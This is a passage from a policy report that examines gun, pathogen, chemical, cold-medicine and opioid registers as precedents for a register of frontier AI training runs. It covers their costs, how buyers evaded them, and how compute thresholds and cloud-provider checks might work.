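This purpose limit is real but narrow. It protects only "natural persons" (human beings), and only in criminal cases. American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so the Constitution would not require Congress to give OpenAI or Anthropic the same protection in an AI register. Congress might still choose to, if it wanted developers to describe failed safety tests candidly. Section 1428 in New York contains no similar protection, and its form requires so little information that it hardly needs one. The need would have been much greater with the long questionnaire that BIS drafted in 2024.

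### Why registered machine guns rarely appear in crime

Congress closed ATF's machine-gun register to new private guns on 19 May 1986, but owners may keep and sell those already on it. About 176,000 can still be sold privately, and because the supply cannot grow, a buyer often pays from $10,000 to more than $30,000 for one.

After the closure, prosecutors kept charging people for failing to register guns that ATF would not have registered. In 1992 one federal appeals court threw out such a conviction because the defendant could not have complied. Two years later another court upheld one, reasoning that the government still had a "preserved, but unused, power to tax", as a footnote in *Jensen v ATF* (2025), from the gun-rights group Citizens Committee for the Right to Keep and Bear Arms (CCRKBA), recounts. The ban remains in force. In November 2026 the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals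 court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, voted nine to eight not to hear a shooting club's challenge to it, as *Full 5th Circ. Won't Hear Challenge to Machine Gun Ban* (Curley, 2026) reports.

Criminals very rarely use registered machine guns. ATF's director told Congress in 1984 that they were not a significant law enforcement problem. Gun-rights writers usually count two killings with them since 1934, both in Ohio, one by a police officer. That count comes from news reports and court cases rather than an official tally, so the true number may be higher, but it is surely far smaller than the thousands of gun homicides each year.

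Price may explain the rarity of crimes with registered machine guns as much as the register does. Few robbers would spend $20,000 on a gun when a stolen pistol costs a few hundred dollars. Screening also matters, because ATF sends applicants' fingerprints to the FBI and refuses people with felony convictions. The buyers who accept the price and the screening are mostly collectors with a lot to lose.

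Silencers help separate these explanations because they cost hundreds of dollars, not tens of thousands. Owners had registered about 1.3 million of them by 2017, when a senior ATF official wrote that criminals very rarely used them in shootings. So price can't be the only explanation. But a silencer also makes a pistol longer and harder to hide, and most criminals may not want one.

The register has also failed to keep automatic weapons away from criminals. Police increasingly find conversion devices, small parts that make an ordinary pistol fire automatically and legally count as machine guns. Police sent ATF 5,454 of them between 2017 and 2021, up from 814 in the previous five years. People who fit them to pistols don't apply to ATF first. *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* (Lickenbrock, 2026), an article for the gun-control group Everytown, cites the killing of the insurance executive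 Brian Thompson as evidence that silencers are dangerous. According to police, the suspect had a 3D-printed silencer, the kind that a register misses.

### What happened when the tax fell to zero

In July 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to take silencers and short-barrelled guns out of the Act as part of a large budget bill. The Senate's parliamentarian, who decides what a budget bill may contain, removed that language, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Florida AG Slashes Red Tape On Rifles, Shotguns*. Congress instead cut the tax to zero from 1 January 2026 for everything except machine guns and destructive devices, which kept the $200 tax. All items covered by the Act must still be registered.

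Gun groups, manufacturers and 15 states argued that the duty to register had lost its legal basis. Judge James Wesley Hendrix agreed on 5 August 2026. He wrote that a tax has to raise at least some money, and that the courts had upheld registration only as a means of collecting this tax. With the tax at zero, registration no longer served that purpose.

The government had two main replies. First, it said the register still helped officials collect a different tax, the $500 or $1,000 that gun dealers and manufacturers pay each year. Hendrix answered that the Act has a separate register of businesses for that tax, and that transfers between those businesses are exempt from the transfer tax. Second, the government said Congress could require registration under its power over interstate commerce. Hendrix refused to consider a power that Congress had not invoked in 1934.

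His second answer seems more doubtful. In 1948 the Supreme Court said that a law's validity does not depend on the power Congress claims to use, and in 2012 it upheld part of Obama's health law as a tax although Congress had called the payment a penalty. The 1994 ruling on unregistrable machine guns also mentioned the commerce power as a possible basis. The Jensen plaintiffs argue that their case differs from that one because Congress had kept the tax on machine guns, whereas in theirs it had set the rate to zero.

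No higher court will settle the point in this case, because the Justice Department told Congress on 1 October that it would not appeal. Members of Congress had urged it not to in a letter that the Office of Senator Daines (2026) published. Diaz (2026) reported in *Judge knocks down a National Firearms Act provision* that two similar lawsuits were under way in Missouri and Kentucky in August.

Hendrix's order protected only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers, but on 9 October ATF stopped requiring anyone in the country to seek approval for these weapons or register them. The National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations* reports that the agency described this as an enforcement choice, not a consequence of the ruling. The Act is unchanged, and people may still register voluntarily.

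ATF warned that it could resume enforcement and that an unregistered silencer is still contraband under the Act. If a later government did resume enforcement, people who had bought silencers in good faith could not normally register them unless the attorney general declared an amnesty, as Congress did in 1968. Owners may also ask ATF by email to delete their entries, so the register will lose some weapons that were already on it.

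Several states allow a silencer only if its owner has registered it with ATF. Maryland's police told residents on 15 October that they still need federal approval and registration. Florida's attorney general, by contrast, promised not to prosecute owners of unregistered short-barrelled guns. Owners in the same position therefore have different duties to ATF in the two states.

Congress could restore the register with a small tax. Under Hendrix's reasoning, the tax only has to raise some revenue, so $5, the former rate for transferring "any other weapon", would apparently be enough. Democrats have since won Congress, and The Trace had expected them to push for the $200 tax again if they did. Congress could pass the tax in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but Trump could veto it.

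As in this episode, a federal AI register could lose its legal basis while officials still want the information. The 2023 duty to report training runs similarly depended on a defence production law. A bill such as the FRONTIER Act would be legally safer if Congress named its commerce power in the text. New York faces less legal risk because states can legislate on public safety without citing a particular power.

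The change may eventually show what the register added. Licensed dealers must still run background checks and keep records of silencer sales, but in many states an owner can now resell a silencer privately without a check or a record. If silencers remain rare in crime after several years, dealers' background checks were probably the main reason they were rare under the register. Researchers will have to allow for differences between states and for any return to enforcement.

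### Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier of laboratory cultures. Congress responded the next year with rules on transferring dangerous pathogens, which officials call select agents. Laboratories that sent or received them had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as the National Academies describe, but laboratories that only kept them did not.

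That gap in scope mattered in autumn 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people. Investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held anthrax. Congress then restricted who may work with select agents, and in 2002 it required anyone who possessed them to register. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* gives the history of these laws.

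Registration of dangerous pathogens is now, in effect, a licensing scheme. A laboratory applies to CDC or the Department of Agriculture before it starts work. It appoints a responsible official, lists the agents, rooms and people involved, and submits plans for safety, security and emergencies. The FBI checks each person. Inspectors visit, and if the agency is satisfied it issues a certificate for up to three years. The laboratory must then get approval for each transfer, keep an inventory, and report any theft, loss or release. Roughly 230 organisations were registered in the early 2020s.

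Inventories work less well for pathogens than for guns. A count will show that a machine gun is missing, but a thief can take a drop of culture, leave the vial in place and grow more. Copying a model's weights also leaves the original file in place, so a register of models would not reveal the theft.

Keeping the inventory is also hard work. In 2009 the US Army's main biodefence institute, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, stopped most of its research on select agents for several months to count its samples. Staff found more than 9,000 vials that were missing from the database. The FBI had concluded the year before that the sender of the anthrax letters was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the same institute with authorised access. A register of laboratories and approved staff would have included him. (A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence against Ivins was not conclusive, and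 he died before any trial.)

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the rules on listed agents cover DNA or RNA that can produce a whole listed virus, but not shorter dangerous sequences. Similarly, a compute threshold does not cover small AI models.

### What the rules cost research

Scientists worried that the rules would obstruct research that protects people from these diseases, a concern that *Pathogen Security* traces to the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman. In a 2009 survey of biodefence researchers, more than 90% thought the government should regulate select agents, and a majority worried about whether they were complying.

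Dias and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act*, tried to measure the effect by dividing the number of scientific papers on anthrax and on Ebola by the US research money for each. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. The last column divides each pathogen's rise in cost per paper by the rise for *Klebsiella*.

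| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told The Scientist that research had become perhaps five times as expensive for anthrax and twice as expensive for Ebola. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, for reasons other than the rules, and her figures don't adjust for this. Adjusting for it cuts the Ebola estimate to about 1.5 times.

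Even the lower figures are uncertain, as Dias and her colleagues acknowledge, and they could not match grants to particular papers. Government spending on biodefence also rose sharply after the anthrax letters. Some of that money went into new buildings and into developing vaccines and drugs, which yield fewer papers per dollar, and papers often appear years after the grant. Anthrax was an obvious target for the new money and also shows the biggest drop, as one would expect if the spending boom caused much of it. *Klebsiella* had no comparable boom, so comparing with it can't correct for this effect.

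The field did not shrink. The total number of papers rose, more researchers published, and laboratories collaborated more, although authors left the field at a higher rate than before. The study therefore suggests that the rules made research more expensive, but gives little idea of how much. The cost of the register itself can't be separated from that of background checks, locked rooms and inspections, because the same laws introduced them all. According to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, agencies such as the Defense Department added to the burden with stricter rules of their own.

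### Screening 40,000 chemical sites to find 3,200

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS, began in 2007. Officials feared that terrorists might attack a plant to release a toxic cloud, or steal chemicals to make a bomb. The Department of Homeland Security listed about 300 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. Any site that held more, including universities and farm suppliers, had to file an online form called a Top-Screen within 60 days.

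DHS used the answers to decide which sites were high risk and told the rest that they had no further duties. A high-risk site then had to assess its weaknesses and write a security plan. DHS would approve the plan and inspect the site.

| Stage | Sites |
|---|---|
| Filed a Top-Screen, 2007 to 2023 | More than 40,000 |
| Provisionally high risk, 2008 | About 7,000 |
| High risk, mid-2014 | About 4,000 |
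| Inspected for compliance with an approved plan by mid-2014 | 39 |
| High risk when the programme lapsed, July 2023 | About 3,200 |

The first filter worked reasonably well, since more than nine out of ten sites had only a form to complete. But by the end of 2011 DHS had thousands of security plans and had approved none. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that reviewing the backlog would take another seven to nine years. DHS then sped up a great deal, and by 2015 GAO expected it to finish the remaining plans in about a year.

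A 2014 report by Senator Tom Coburn's staff put federal spending on the programme at $595 million, or about $148,000 for each high-risk site. By the early 2020s the budget was around $75 million a year, or roughly $23,000 per site. Neither figure includes what owners paid for fences, cameras and guards.

The wide scope of CFATS didn't guarantee that every site would file. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, detonated its ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people. The company had told a state agency that it stored 270 tons, far above the federal threshold, but had never filed a Top-Screen. DHS learned about the site from the news. A CFATS inspection might not have prevented the explosion, because the programme dealt with terrorism, not fire safety. But DHS could have found the site earlier by comparing its list with the state's.

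In 2015 GAO estimated that 44% of the sites with a toxic release risk, about 2,700 of 6,400, had miscalculated the distance over which a release could hurt people. DHS used that distance to rank the sites, so it may have put some in the wrong group. GAO also found that 34 of the first 69 sites to have a compliance inspection were not fully following their own plans.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could not say how much safer its chemical security programme had made the sites. It had developed a score for security plans, but the Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that the score did not measure whether a site was less vulnerable to attack. DHS also could not count the attacks that the programme had prevented. Terrorists had not carried out a major attack on an American chemical plant before the programme existed, so the absence of one afterwards is very weak evidence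 that it worked.

DHS's best evidence of success was that more than 3,000 sites had removed, reduced or changed their stocks of listed chemicals. Some probably did so to avoid the paperwork, which would still be a success if it left less to steal. But a company can also get below a threshold by splitting its stock between two sites or taking more frequent deliveries, and DHS's count doesn't separate these cases.

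DHS restricted who could see the security plans to keep them from terrorists, but this secrecy could also leave local emergency planners without information they needed. In 2018, GAO asked 15 local emergency planning committees, which include firefighters, whether they had access to the programme's online data about nearby sites, and 13 said they did not. Firefighters at West had gone into a burning building full of ammonium nitrate, and most of the dead were emergency responders.

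For AI, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) are a more useful precedent than the machine-gun register, because they combined a short form for many sites with heavier duties for a few. A state could ask every developer training a model with more than 10^23 operations for a one-page filing, then choose which ones to question further. It would need enough staff to follow up with those developers.

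Congress had given CFATS authority only for limited periods. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick Senate vote because he wanted a review of whether the programme duplicated others. The authority lapsed on 28 July, and the agency in charge stopped inspecting sites and checking names against the government's terrorist watchlist. It had been inspecting about 160 sites a month, and had found a security gap in more than a third of inspections. It had been checking about 9,000 names a month. The agency could still offer advice, but it could no longer require new sites to file a form or existing sites to report changes in their chemicals.

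## Registering sales: cold medicine and opioid prescriptions

The chemical programme covered stocks held at plants and warehouses. Another American law covers pseudoephedrine, which people buy one box at a time. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in cold and allergy medicines such as Sudafed and the main ingredient of home-made methamphetamine. Home laboratories can explode and burn the people in them, and they leave poisonous waste. Police reported that these laboratories affected more than 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013).

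### The logbook

Congress passed the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act in March 2006. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006) sets out the new duties. Shops must keep the cold medicine covered by the act behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Customers must show photo identification and sign a logbook with their name, address and the time, and the shop must keep each entry for at least two years. Only a single pack of 60 milligrams or less is exempt.

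A shop may sell one person at most 3.6 grams a day, or 146 ordinary 30-milligram tablets. A customer may buy at most 9 grams, or 366 tablets, in 30 days. An adult taking the maximum labeled dose would need 45 days to finish that many, so the limit rarely restricts a patient buying only for themselves.

The monthly limit binds the customer, and ordinary shops have no duty to enforce it. DEA's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006) explained that shops didn't have to add up a customer's purchases, even within one chain. DEA left out an older rule that a chain must be able to spot the same buyer at several branches. Congress had also made a shop liable to a civil penalty for breaking the daily limit only if it knew about the breach without looking in its logbook. Someone could therefore buy from five pharmacies in an afternoon, signing her real name each time, and nobody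 would notice unless an officer collected the logbooks and compared them.

DEA estimated that between 89,000 and 118,000 businesses might have to comply. Each sale would take one or two minutes longer, and a shop would spend $200 to $600 on storage. DEA said it could not estimate the total cost, because it didn't know how many sales there were or how many shops would stop stocking the medicine.

### Refusing the sale

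Some states then linked the logbooks electronically. By December 2012, 17 of them used the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which the medicine's manufacturers pay for. The clerk enters the customer's identification, and the system adds up what that person has bought in all the participating states. If the new purchase would exceed a limit, the system displays an instruction to refuse the sale. The clerk can override the instruction, for example if the customer threatens her.

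In 2011 the system recorded 15.5 million purchases in 11 states and blocked about 435,000, or one attempt in 37. At DEA's figure of one or two extra minutes each, the recorded purchases would have taken customers and clerks between 260,000 and 520,000 additional hours. Nobody knows how many of the blocked customers wanted to make methamphetamine.

Police nationwide reported more than 24,000 laboratories, dumps and equipment seizures in 2004, about 7,000 in 2007 and more than 15,000 in 2010. In the three states that had tracked sales electronically for longest, GAO found that the count rose between 2007 and 2011, from 310 to 1,758 in Kentucky, from 603 to 2,326 in Tennessee and from 114 to 1,006 in Oklahoma. The Tennessee Comptroller's *Comptroller Releases Report on Methamphetamine Production in Tennessee* (2013) also reported that small laboratories had carried on despite the tracking. It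 is hard to find any sign of success in these figures, but they don't prove that tracking was useless. States with a bad and worsening problem were more likely to adopt it, and the count might have risen further without it.

Makers adapted in two main ways. They found a quicker method that used less pseudoephedrine and hardly any equipment, so they needed fewer boxes. They also recruited other people, including students, homeless people and the elderly, to buy the legal maximum, a practice called smurfing. A box that cost $7 could sell for $30 to $100. Each buyer stayed under the limit, so the system did not block the sales.

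Others used false identification. In 2012 police in Tennessee found that a group of at least eight people had used more than 70 false identities to buy 664 grams over nine months, during which the system blocked them once.

Blocking sales also made it harder for police to investigate buyers. Before NPLEx, Indiana and Tennessee had systems that let unlawful sales go through and flagged the buyers, which gave officers grounds for a search warrant. Once the system blocked the sale, there was no offence to investigate. Officers could still put a watch on a named person, and prosecutors used the records to estimate how much a defendant had bought.

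### Fewer laboratories, about as much methamphetamine

Thirty-five states had imposed their own limits on sales of these medicines, at different dates between 2004 and 2006. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, used those dates to separate the laws' effect from the national trend. For each month, they compared the change in states that already had a law with the change in states that did not, allowing for each state's own trend.

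| Outcome | Change after a state's law |
|---|---|
| Laboratories that police found | Down 36% |
| Production capacity of laboratories in the state | Down about 26% |
| Street price, about $49 a gram before | Between $1.83 lower and $2.89 higher, not significant |
| Purity | Up 7 to 10%, weakly significant |
| Positive drug tests at work | No change |
| Hospital admissions with a sign of amphetamine use | No significant change, but a less precise estimate |
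| Arrests for possessing or selling this class of drug | No clear change |

The number of laboratories that police find is only a stand-in for the number that exist. Dobkin and colleagues point out that the logbooks may have helped police find laboratories, in which case the true fall was larger than 36%. The workplace tests end in April 2006, so they cover the late-adopting states for only a few months.

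The bigger weakness, for judging registers, is that the laws combined several measures. Most limited quantities and moved the medicine behind the counter, and 24 of the 35 states also required a logbook. The researchers dated each law from its earliest measure because the measures were introduced almost together. Their 36% is therefore the effect of all the measures combined, and quantity limits or locked cabinets may account for most of it.

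Use did not fall, most likely because home laboratories had never supplied most of the methamphetamine. DEA attributed about 35% of the supply to small laboratories in 2004 and expected their share to fall back towards 20%, with large Mexican producers supplying the rest. Seizures at the south-western border rose by 19% between 2004 and 2006. A later federal assessment found that methamphetamine was at its purest and cheapest since 2005, according to Reason's *Congress Restricted Access to Allergy Pills*, a commentary hostile to the law.

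Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine in 2008 and 2009, and manufacturers there switched to other chemicals. American police found fewer than 1,000 methamphetamine laboratories in 2019, probably because the imported drug had become so cheap that few people bothered to make their own. Deaths involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants rose from nearly 1,000 in 2005, probably an undercount, to more than 32,000 in 2021. Many of the later deaths also involved fentanyl, a very strong opioid.

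The law did fairly well at reducing the number of home laboratories, which has some value for neighbours, children and police officers, but it mostly failed if its purpose was to reduce the amount of methamphetamine.

An earlier operation temporarily came closer to the wider purpose. In 1995 federal agents closed two companies that may have supplied more than half of the ingredients for the country's methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price tripled, purity fell from 90% to 20%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half. The price returned to normal within four months, and most of the other measures did so within about 18 months. The disruption was temporary despite its size, but it did affect users, and the operation targeted two suppliers rather than 100,000 shops.

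### Requiring a prescription instead

Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and made pseudoephedrine available only on prescription. In Mississippi the number of laboratories fell by 66% from its peak, to about 321 in 2011. Part of that fall may be due to police reporting fewer of the laboratories they found, since they report them partly to get federal money for cleaning them up, and the money ran out for most of 2011. Laboratories also became less common in most of the neighbouring states.

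Oregon's count had already fallen by 63% the year before the prescription rule. By 2011 Washington's had fallen by 94% and California's by 76%, though neither state had such a rule. After adjusting for differences between states, GAO still found that Oregon's rule was associated with a drop of more than 90%. Two other studies found no significant effect, and GAO attributed the disagreement to differences in the models and in the dates of the data. The evidence for the prescription rule is stronger than the evidence for electronic tracking, but it isn't overwhelming.

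Mississippi's sales show that the rule also affected ordinary buyers. People there bought or were prescribed about 749,000 packs of pseudoephedrine in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011. Sales of phenylephrine, the decongestant that manufacturers offered as a replacement, did not rise. Some of the lost sales had presumably been going to methamphetamine laboratories, but people with Mississippi identification also made over 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states, and others may have gone without a decongestant. In 2023 advisers to the Food and Drug Administration agreed unanimously that phenylephrine tablets don't relieve congestion, and the agency has since proposed withdrawing approval.

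Doctors in Oregon and Mississippi could often prescribe the medicine by telephone, and their associations reported little extra work. Police in the two states knew of no laboratory that had used prescribed tablets. A doctor decides whether a patient should have the medicine at all, whereas NPLEx only checks whether purchases recorded under an identity exceed the limit.

### Prescription monitoring: may check or must check

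Opioids are painkillers such as oxycodone, and American doctors prescribed them freely in the 2000s. Some patients collected prescriptions from several doctors who didn't know about each other, a practice called doctor shopping. States responded with prescription monitoring programmes. Whenever a pharmacy dispenses a controlled drug, it reports the patient, the drug, the quantity and the prescriber to a state database, and a doctor can look up the patient before writing another prescription. In many states the police can look too. Missouri was the last state to set up a programme, in 2023.

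For years, using the database was voluntary. In a 2014 survey of primary care doctors by Lainie Rutkow and colleagues, 72% knew about their state's programme and only 53% had ever used it. Kentucky had already made checks compulsory in most cases in 2012, and other states followed.

Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey compared the two arrangements in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* (2018). They used prescription claims from 2007 to 2013 in Medicare, the federal health insurance for elderly and disabled people, and followed states before and after each change. They found no effect on misuse where doctors could choose whether to consult the database. Where doctors had to consult it, the share of patients who got opioids from five or more doctors fell by about 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%.

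The effect was larger in states that required a check in a broad range of cases than in states that required one only if the doctor was suspicious. This makes sense, because a patient's history is often what would make a doctor suspicious, and she doesn't see it until she checks.

These results come about as close as any research on registers to isolating the effect of a single step, because the states had similar databases and differed mainly in whether someone had to check them. But the patients were mostly over 65, and a state that passes a strict rule may be acting against opioids in other ways at the same time. Doctor shopping is also only one source of misused pills. In federal surveys, about half of the people who misuse painkillers say they got the last ones from a friend or relative.

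Part of the effect may come from the nuisance of checking the database rather than from the information in it. Abby Alpert, Sarah Dykstra and Mireille Jacobson studied Kentucky's rule and found that doctors also prescribed fewer opioids to patients with no history in the database, for whom a check could reveal nothing. They concluded that the nuisance explained most of the fall in prescribing. Some of those patients probably didn't need an opioid, but the nuisance discourages prescribing whether or not the patient needs one.

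### Deaths, and patients who lost their medicine

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Stephen Patrick and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* (2016) that states had 1.12 fewer opioid deaths per 100,000 people in the year after they started a programme, with larger falls where the programme covered more drugs and updated its data at least weekly. A review of 17 studies by David Fink and colleagues, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* (2018), found low-strength evidence that monitoring reduced fatal overdoses. Three of the six studies that looked at heroin found that heroin overdoses rose.

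A 2021 study by Bokyung Kim in the *Journal of Health Economics* looked specifically at compulsory checks. Two years after the checks began, states that required them had about 0.9 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in each half-year than other states. People who could no longer get pills may have turned to heroin, which is more dangerous. But fentanyl was spreading through the heroin supply in the eastern United States during the same years, and several of the states with early mandates were there, so fentanyl may explain some of the difference.

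Patients who depended on opioids could also lose their treatment. Elizabeth Oliva and colleagues followed about 1.4 million veterans who had received opioids (*BMJ*, 2020). The risk of death from overdose or suicide was higher after treatment stopped, and it rose with the length of treatment. Among patients treated for more than 400 days, stopping was associated with nearly seven times the risk. Alicia Agnoli and colleagues studied about 114,000 patients on stable high doses (*JAMA*, 2021). Those whose doctors reduced the dose had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal crises per 100 patients a year, compared with 5.5 among the others.

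Neither study shows that monitoring caused these harms. Doctors often stop a prescription because the patient is already doing badly, and new national guidelines in 2016 also advised them to prescribe less. The studies do show that a refusal can hurt the person refused, which matters more when the decision is based on a database entry that may be wrong or lack context.

### From record to refusal

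Following one sale is the easiest way to see how these registers differ. Someone records the sale, and the seller checks that record before the next one. The seller, a doctor or a computer then decides whether to allow the new sale. A buyer who is refused gives up or finds a substitute.

| Register | Query | Decision | Refusal | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper logbook | None required | Only the daily limit | Rare | The next pharmacy |
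| NPLEx | Automatic | Fixed limit | Automatic | Recruited buyers, false identities, imports |
| Opioid database, voluntary | If the doctor wants to | Doctor's judgement | Uncommon | Hardly needed |
| Opioid database, compulsory | Required | Doctor's judgement | More common | Other people's pills, perhaps heroin |
| New York's AI register | None required | None | None | Hardly needed |

Every later step depends on a query to the register. Without a mandatory check, the record may be complete and accurate, as the logbooks often were, and still have no effect on the sale. NPLEx shows that adding the query isn't enough if buyers can find a substitute cheaply.

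A cloud company that rents out chips is the closest AI equivalent of a pharmacy counter. On chips that average 40% of 10^15 operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A law could require a cloud company to check the register before it sells one customer more than, say, 7 million chip-hours in a year, about $14 million worth at $2 an hour. If the customer had no current entry, the company would have to withhold the chips until the customer filed one.

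New York could not simply add this check to section 1428. DIGIT will publish the list of registered companies, so a cloud company could look up a customer in seconds. But a developer with $400 million in revenue has no duty to register, so the cloud company could not tell from a missing name whether the customer was breaking the law. The simplest fix is to drop the revenue test for anybody who buys that much compute, though this would widen the scope of registration. Alternatively, the customer could sign a statement that it is exempt, and the cloud company would keep a copy.

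Customers could also split their orders, as smurfs do. This is harder with chips than with tablets, because chips in twenty data centres belonging to different companies are very awkward to use for a single training run. Splitting an order over time is easier, since a developer can train for a month with one company, save the model and carry on with another. Catching this would require a shared running total, like the one in NPLEx, and cloud companies that know who their customers really are. The total would show a government or a competitor how much each customer is buying.

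A check on cloud sales would miss developers that own their chips. The largest developers have their own data centres or long contracts for whole sites, so the check would mostly affect companies just below them in size. To reach the largest developers, the law would have to require a check when the chips themselves are sold. Customers could also avoid the check by renting from foreign cloud companies, much as Mexican laboratories supplied methamphetamine after the United States restricted cold medicine sales.

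A compulsory check on cloud computing sales would cost little to run, because only a small number of companies can supply 7 million chip-hours to one customer. In that respect the cloud market looks more like the two suppliers of 1995 than the pharmacies that sold cold medicine in 2006. Lawmakers would still have to choose between blocking orders and investigating them, as Indiana and Tennessee found. If a cloud company only refuses an order, the customer goes elsewhere and no official hears of it, so a duty to refuse would work better with a duty to report the refused order.

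## Checking that what is registered is true and complete

A cloud company that checks a register before renting out chips depends on other people having filled it in properly. They may have entered something untrue, on purpose or by mistake (false declaration), or failed to file when they should have (non-declaration).

Officials can test whether a declaration is false because the entry gives them something to inspect. If a developer reports a training run of 7 × 10^25 operations at a particular site, an inspector can go there and ask for the logs. If a company declares nothing, an inspector has nowhere to start. The register looks the same whether the company hid a run or never did one, and nobody can randomly sample missing entries to estimate how many there are. Canada's auditors could work out what share of gun entries had a wrong serial number, but not how many guns were missing from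 the register. To find missing entries, officials need to compare the register with a second list that somebody compiled for another reason.

### What inspectors learn from chemical declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the longest record of checking declarations from industry. Each of its 193 member states collects information from its companies and passes it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate. In Britain, the responsible office deals with about 350 organisations a year, which must answer its questions and let inspectors in, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

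The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with hardly any use except as weapons, such as sarin. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, and Schedule 2 falls in between. The quantity a plant may handle before it must declare rises from one kilogram for the most sensitive Schedule 2 chemical to 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals must also declare. OPCW (2025) gives the number of sites open to inspection at the end of 2024 and the number of inspections that year. The last column divides one by the other.

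| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Years to visit every site at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

So the inspectorate visits the most dangerous sites often and most of the others about once in a generation. The 200 inspections took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 each. In 108 of them, the inspectors recommended that the country add information to its declaration, and in 11 they raised issues that needed further attention. Three teams arrived at plants that were not subject to inspection, because the declarations were wrong. These are mostly clerical faults, and the inspectors found them only because they had an address to visit.

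The treaty also has a check that needs no visit. When a listed chemical crosses a border, the exporting and importing countries both declare the shipment, and the inspectorate compares the two figures. In the declarations for 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold (70%) didn't match, and the mismatches involved 89 countries. Most of these probably come from different bookkeeping, for example when a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January. But with so many mismatches, a real diversion is hard to spot.

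Syria shows how hard it is to find what a country has failed to declare. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, and a special team has questioned that declaration since 2014. Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and six chemical warfare agents it had left out. At the end of 2024, OPCW still listed 19 of the team's 26 issues as unresolved. The inspectors made this progress because they had a declaration to check and the backing of the UN Security Council. If a country declares nothing, another member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not. No member asked for one in 2024, and apparently none ever has.

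The Chemical Weapons Convention uses its lists of chemicals only to determine who has to file declarations. Its general purpose criterion defines what is illegal: any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the lists, because waterworks need it, but a government that attacks a town with it breaks the treaty.

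Lawmakers could separate registration from prohibition in the same way for AI. A compute threshold would decide who registers, and a ban on, for example, training a model to design biological weapons would apply to models of any size. This would close the legal gap for small models, but it wouldn't help officials find a banned one, since they would still be looking mainly at registered companies.

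### Cloud bills and customer identity

Companies that rent out chips keep records for their own reasons, which makes those records useful for checking the register. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what these companies already collect and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Record | What it shows | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Who the customer is | Much of it |
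| Type of chips rented, and for how long | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly, because the bill depends on it |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| Code and training data | What the model is | The cloud company can't normally see these |

The bill gives only an upper limit on the computation a customer used. The company in the earlier example rented 25,000 chips for 90 days, enough for up to 1.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice New York's threshold. Because it kept the chips only 40% busy, it actually used 7.8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. An official who saw the bill would have reason to question the company but could not tell whether it had to register. Settling that would require the cloud company to read the counters on the chips, which some cloud companies already do to keep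 their machines running well.

Telling training apart from other work is harder. Researchers have built programs that identify the type of AI job from technical data with about 95% accuracy, but mostly tested them on jobs they had run themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. Suppose a cloud company runs 2,000 large jobs a year, ten of them training runs above the threshold. A program that is wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of those runs and about 100 other jobs, so roughly nine in ten of its flags would be false. Heim and colleagues suggest looking only at the largest customers, asking them what they are doing, and using the program to check their answers.

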